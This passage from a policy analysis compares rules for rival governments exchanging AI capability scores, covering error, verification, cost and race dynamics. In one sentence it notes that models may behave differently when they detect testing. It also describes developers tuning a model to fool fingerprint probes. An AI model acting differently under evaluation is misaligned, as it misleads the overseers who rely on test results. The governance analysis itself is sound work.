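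Triggers would not solve this either, because Country A would owe Country B a notice every week or every day, and officials could hardly clear each one before it was obsolete. Models would also reach the top scores on the tests. Zero Energy's designers needed months to produce something harder than the network that Mythos Preview had completed. With models advancing so quickly, a test might be too easy before its designers had finished it.

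The scenario is speculative. IFP says that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, and that data shortages could slow progress. Skills that improve on tasks with checkable answers might also fail to carry over to messier work. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

Even with a much milder acceleration, reporting every six months would be too slow. Globaia describes forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, based on METR's estimate. If the recent speed-up was a one-time change, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the pace of 2024 and early 2025. If each gain speeds up the next, it would bring four to five years' worth. In the second case, at 15 index points per year of progress, an eight-month-old declaration would be about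 45 points too low, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2.

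## What each rule would tell a rival government, and at what cost

How far Country B's information lags behind Country A's progress depends on the pace of that progress and on the reporting rule. This section applies several rules to the same invented year to show how much the choice of rule matters.

### One year under five rules

Country A's best system starts the year at 140 on a capability index like Epoch AI's. A new scaffold adds 6 points in month 2, post-training adds 3 in month 5, a larger inference budget adds 2 in month 8, and a new model adds 9 in month 10, bringing the country's best score to 160. A 20-point rise in a year is fast, but the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by as much between November 2025 and November 2026.

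Country B knows the opening score. It receives each later report one month after the test, and until then it relies on the last score it has. Under the allowance rule, it also adds 1.5 points to that score for every month since the latest test it knows of. Under the two trigger rules, Country A tests as soon as something changes.

| Rule | Reports received | Average error (points) | Worst error (points) |
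|---|---|---|---|
| Test every six months | 1 | 5.2 | 11 |
| Test every three months | 3 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Report new weights only | 2 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Report a change of at least 5 points since the last report | 3 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Test every six months, with an allowance | 1 | 1.9 | 5 |

With plain six-monthly tests, Country A scores 149 at month 6 and Country B hears at month 7. Until then, Country B's figure of 140 is 6 points too low for three months and 9 points too low for two. The new figure is correct for a month, then 2 points too low for two months and 11 points too low for the last two, because the next result arrives after the year has ended. The average error is

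(3 × 6 + 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 11)/12 = 62/12 = 5.2 points

Quarterly tests cut this by about a third, but Country B still hears nothing about the new model before the year ends. If Country A reports only new weights, Country B learns about the scaffold four months late, and only because Country A used it to test the retrained model. Under the score-change rule, Country B learns about the scaffold within a month. The 3-point gain from post-training doesn't trigger a report, but the larger budget then brings the total change since the last report to 5 points, which does.

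The allowance rule does best with a single report, partly because 1.5 points a month is close to the true pace. With an allowance of 1.25 points a month, the rate of Epoch AI's index since 2024, the average error would be 2.1. The errors also depend on the order of the gains. If the same four gains came in reverse, with the new model first and the scaffold last, the allowance and score-change rules would tie at 2.2, the new-weights rule would improve to 2.7, and plain six-monthly tests would worsen to 6.1.

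If Country A's score instead stays at 140 all year, the allowance rule is wrong by 5.3 points on average and by 10.5 just before the report arrives at month 7, while the other four rules make no error. A government that expects its rival to slow down should therefore be wary of the allowance rule, even though it does best when the rival speeds up.

### Judging a lead, planning defences and seeking talks

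Average error is a crude guide, because Country B would want the score for a purpose, perhaps to learn who is ahead, what attacks to prepare for, or whether to propose talks.

Suppose Country B's best system scores 150 all year, and Country A overtakes it at month 8. Country B's defence officials want to avoid underestimating Country A by 5 points or more (about four months of progress at the usual rate). Its diplomats have decided to propose talks once Country A passes 145, which happens at month 2. The table applies these three tests to the same invented year.

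| Rule | Months wrong about who leads | Months underestimating by 5 points or more | Months late in learning that Country A has passed 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Every three months | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| New weights only | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Change of at least 5 points | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Six-monthly with an allowance | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The smaller a country's lead, the more recent a score must be to judge it. If Country B's system scored 130 instead of 150, all five rules would correctly show Country A ahead throughout the year. When the two are close, even a small error can show the wrong country ahead. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. If the estimate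 is right, judging the lead would have required more recent scores in autumn than in January.

If Country B compares its own current score with Country A's old one, it will overestimate its position relative to Country A. It loses nothing by instead using its own score from the date of Country A's test, which shows the true lead on that date.

A rival government may also need less precision than it thinks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used agents' results on some of a test's tasks to predict their scores on the whole test, across eight tests. The predicted scores became much less accurate when the agents used a scaffold that was not in the data behind the predictions, but the best method for selecting tasks still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. A short test may therefore be enough to show who is ahead when the gap is wide. The wrongly ordered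 pairs probably include many of the close ones, so a short test would be least reliable for rivals a few points apart.

For defence, an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate, which mainly wastes money. Regulators who rely on tests of this kind must make several assumptions, according to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). One is that developers test often enough to catch warning signs before the dangerous ability appears. Nobody can yet predict how far in advance those signs will appear, or whether they will appear in advance at all.

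The allowance rule is less safe for defence than it looks in the table. An index rises a few points at a time, but a particular attack can go from never succeeding to always succeeding between one model and the next, as happened on AISI's hardest simulated network. Defence officials would therefore need prompt notice of a new model even if its index score were close to the forecast.

Diplomats can work with much older scores. The first official American–Chinese talks on AI came six months after the presidents' meeting that led to them, so learning five months late that a rival has passed some level would be inconvenient but not disastrous. According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings Institution that arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because there is no data for such negotiations. Even six-month-old scores would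 supply some of that data.

### What Country B could check

All these figures assume that Country A obeys the rule. How easily Country B could detect a breach varies a great deal.

| Rule | What Country B could notice | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | A missing or late report | A weak scaffold on test day |
| New weights | An undeclared model on public sale | Retraining of a model in internal use |
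| Change in score | A public product that clearly beats the declared score | A gain that Country A never tested for |
| Allowance | An expired range | A careless re-test that keeps the allowance low |

A missed reporting date is obvious to a rival government, as it was when Russia and the United States stopped exchanging New START data. The rival could hardly detect an unreported scaffold change, though, and in the hypothetical year such a change accounted for 6 points in the score.

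A model fingerprint could show that Country A tested the model it declared, and that a later copy has the same weights. But Country B needs a trustworthy way to get the fingerprint, and it can't rely on a company's own labels. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 replies to one fixed prompt, sent to six OpenAI model names over two months. Each reply came with a code from OpenAI for the configuration that produced it. Even the four names tied to a dated version returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. New hardware or serving software can change the code, so an outsider can't tell from the name or the code whether the weights changed.

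An outsider can instead send a model probing questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. One method that Ristea and Mavroudis describe needs only eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But a developer that knows the questions can adjust a new version to answer them like the old one, and a rival state would have good reason to try this.

Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor an encrypted test, into a sealed part of a processor. The processor runs the test without revealing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer. It then signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions. Two governments could use the statement to confirm which model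 got the score and on which test.

The prototype was slow and ran a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, a Heron 4 task that used its full budget of 2 million tokens would take nearly 13 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to cut the extra cost to as little as fivefold. Both governments must also trust the maker of the hardware, here Amazon, and Beijing would be very unlikely to do so. Running the test on several makers' hardware would help, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

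Test logs record what the model did during a test, including its tool calls, its answers and how many tokens it used. With the logs, Country B could see whether Country A had used the declared scaffold and budget or had stopped runs early. Country A could invent a log, so someone has to check it against the model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes a fingerprint and records the numbers behind each choice of token, and auditors check randomly chosen answers. At about 1 kilobyte per token, the records for a full Heron 4 test with 200 tasks would take up at most 400 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

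In a challenge re-test, Country B would demand a new test of the declared model at short notice. If Country B chose the tasks, it could check whether the declared score was roughly right. With 200 new tasks, however, chance alone could explain a difference of almost 10 points from a declared 62%. If Country B also chose the scaffold, it might discover that Country A's testers had been careless or had held something back. Even an honest re-test might mislead, because models may behave differently once they detect that they are being tested.

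None of these methods would find a model that Country A keeps secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss non-public uses, including systems for cyber attacks. A laboratory could also deceive its auditors by choosing which model to show them, as Brundage notes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He proposes paying whistleblowers worldwide who expose such false claims, much as American regulators pay people who report financial fraud, but Country A would probably treat these informants as spies.

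Self-reported test results are the easiest evidence to arrange, but also the weakest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up such reporting within a year, but says the results provide "very little confidence" by themselves. It estimates that hardware-based proof that a tested model is the same one that was trained and deployed is one to four years away. Brundage thinks armed forces may eventually test each other's AI systems, as nuclear rivals once allowed each other to inspect weapons sites, but that this needs stronger foundations than exist today.

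### What frequent testing costs

The table shows how some of the burdens of testing grow with the number of tests a year. It assumes that each full evaluation takes one to two weeks, as METR's do, and uses 200 new tasks from a stock of 1,200. The prices are for one run of a leading model on five public tests. The last column assumes a 2.5% chance per test of mistaking luck for a real rise in capability.

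| Tests a year | Evaluators' time | Price of five public tests | How long 1,200 tasks last | Chance of at least one false rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 4 weeks | $5,500 to $11,400 | 3 years | 5% |
| 4 | 4 to 8 weeks | $11,000 to $22,800 | 18 months | 10% |
| 12 | 12 to 24 weeks | $33,000 to $68,400 | 6 months | 26% |

The prices come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which lists what it cost to run three leading models on five tests, mostly of programming, in June 2026. One run of all five cost between $2,747 and $5,699, depending on the model. Other tests cost more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that one long research task cost between $3.90 and $89.90 on average, depending on the model, so a set of 200 could cost up to $18,000. Ndzomga cites a leaderboard that spent about $40,000 to evaluate agents on nine tests.

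These sums matter to universities, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the overall cost of testing is rising even though running a model at a given level of ability is getting cheaper. They are trivial for a government, because even monthly testing with ten attempts at every task would cost under $700,000 a year for the five tests in the table.

Skilled evaluators are harder to find than money. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a network of government testing bodies whose members still disagree about which measures to prioritise when money, people and time are short. With monthly tests, a team could spend up to half the year on one country's best model, leaving little time to write harder tests, which it would need sooner if models were improving quickly.

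Two shortcuts could save some of this effort. Ndzomga found that testers can drop 44% to 70% of the tasks and still rank agents well if they keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. Shi and colleagues trained a program to stop a run once success or failure looks certain. This cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% and changed their scores by only one or two points on average. But the program learns from earlier agents, so it may misjudge a new one that works differently. Governments could reasonably use it for frequent screening, but not for a score that a rival might dispute.

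Every test also exposes questions. If Country A's engineers see the questions, they can train the next model on them, deliberately or not, and inflate later scores. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a Canadian member of the same network, recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. It suggests that impartial bodies, such as the network's members, keep the hidden questions. The network includes the United States but not China, so Beijing would probably want a different custodian. The questions in hacking tests could also help an attacker.

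Frequent scores also give a rival clues for its own research. In the invented year, the only six-monthly report Country B receives shows a rise of 9 points. Quarterly reports would show a rise of 6 points and then one of 3. If the model's fingerprint hadn't changed before the first quarterly report, Country B would know that the 6 points came from a scaffold or a larger budget, and its engineers would know where to look for similar gains.

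Hearing that something is possible can be enough to make a rival pursue it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a leading state may refuse to cooperate if it thinks doing so would help its rival catch up.

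In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose limiting such leaks within one country by having developers tell each other about risks but give details of development only to the government. They admit that the two categories overlap. A hacking score belongs in both because it describes a danger and shows how capable the model is. Rival governments have no higher authority that could receive the sensitive information.

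More tests also mean more chances of a false alarm. In an example from AAIMES Network, a model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83, but officials who see a rival's score rise four points may not consider the margin of error.

### More contact or a faster race

One argument for frequent reporting is that it brings governments into contact. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes shared AI tests as a confidence-building measure. It concedes that states may hide poor results, or stay out altogether to keep their abilities secret, but argues that repeated dealings can reveal common interests and make agreements easier to enforce. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, gave a more self-interested reason in July, saying that talking is how the United States gets "visibility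 into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Slow news about a rival may also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the more likely it is that a disaster ruins both. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news arrives late, they go further, and if it arrives late enough, both may race on until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to the United States and China.

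A capability score would be a slow way to learn that a rival has stopped developing more capable AI. Suppose Country A's score would otherwise rise steadily, and the country stops development halfway between two six-monthly tests. The next result still shows a rise from the months before it stopped, and only the following result is flat. With a reporting lag of one month, Country B waits between 7 and 13 months for a flat result, depending on when Country A stops. With quarterly tests it waits 4 to 7 months, and with monthly tests 2 to 3. Real scores rise in jumps, so even a flat result might only mean that the next model isn't ready.

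Faster detection doesn't always help in Fudenberg and Koh's model either. When the companies are unsure whether their rival would ever stop, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first instead of stopping at once. Very fast detection removes this problem.

Other work suggests that reports can speed up a race. Ding models a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may conclude from it that the laboratory is ahead and accelerate its own research. In an example with invented values, the competitor accelerates after 61% of warnings, and the warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. With a larger reward for reporting, laboratories issue more warnings, the competitor accelerates after every one, and the warnings increase the risk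 overall.

Ding's remedy is to add a confidential channel to the defenders. In the first example, 61% of public warnings lead the competitor to accelerate without this channel, and 8% do with it. Rival governments can't use the channel in that form for their declarations, because the competitor's government receives the report. Compulsory reporting would also provoke more acceleration per report than voluntary warnings do in that example, since the most advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent. But the warnings in the model contain no scores, and a declared score could calm a rival that had feared something worse.

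Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, try to work out which effect is stronger. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each can sacrifice safety for speed. The chance that a state wins depends on its lead and on how decisive a lead is:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead))

With a lead of 0.5, the chance is 62% if *m* is 1 and 99% if *m* is 10. When states learn each other's abilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. On average, disaster is less likely with openness than with secrecy, unless *m* is high. If the gap between American and Chinese AI models is only 3%, the two countries are in the position where the theoretical model predicts that openness does the most harm.

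There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose in each round between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The results supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so, and seemed more likely to when they were behind. The second result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. All the players could see what their opponents did, so the experiment can't show whether less frequent news would have made them more careful.

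The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each assumes that a report reveals something different. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh learn whether a rival has stopped, while the competitor in Ding learns that a rival may be ahead. Frequent scores would therefore be most useful between states that have agreed to slow down and want to check that the other is doing so. If states are still racing, each new score is more likely to give them a reason to go faster.

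Governments can also meet often without exchanging scores each time. China Daily reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and building from there. Brundage likewise suggests that each side release a little more as the other responds in kind. Under either plan, officials could meet every month and still exchange scores only twice a year. The scores would be no newer, but Country B could ask about a rumoured model without waiting for the next report.
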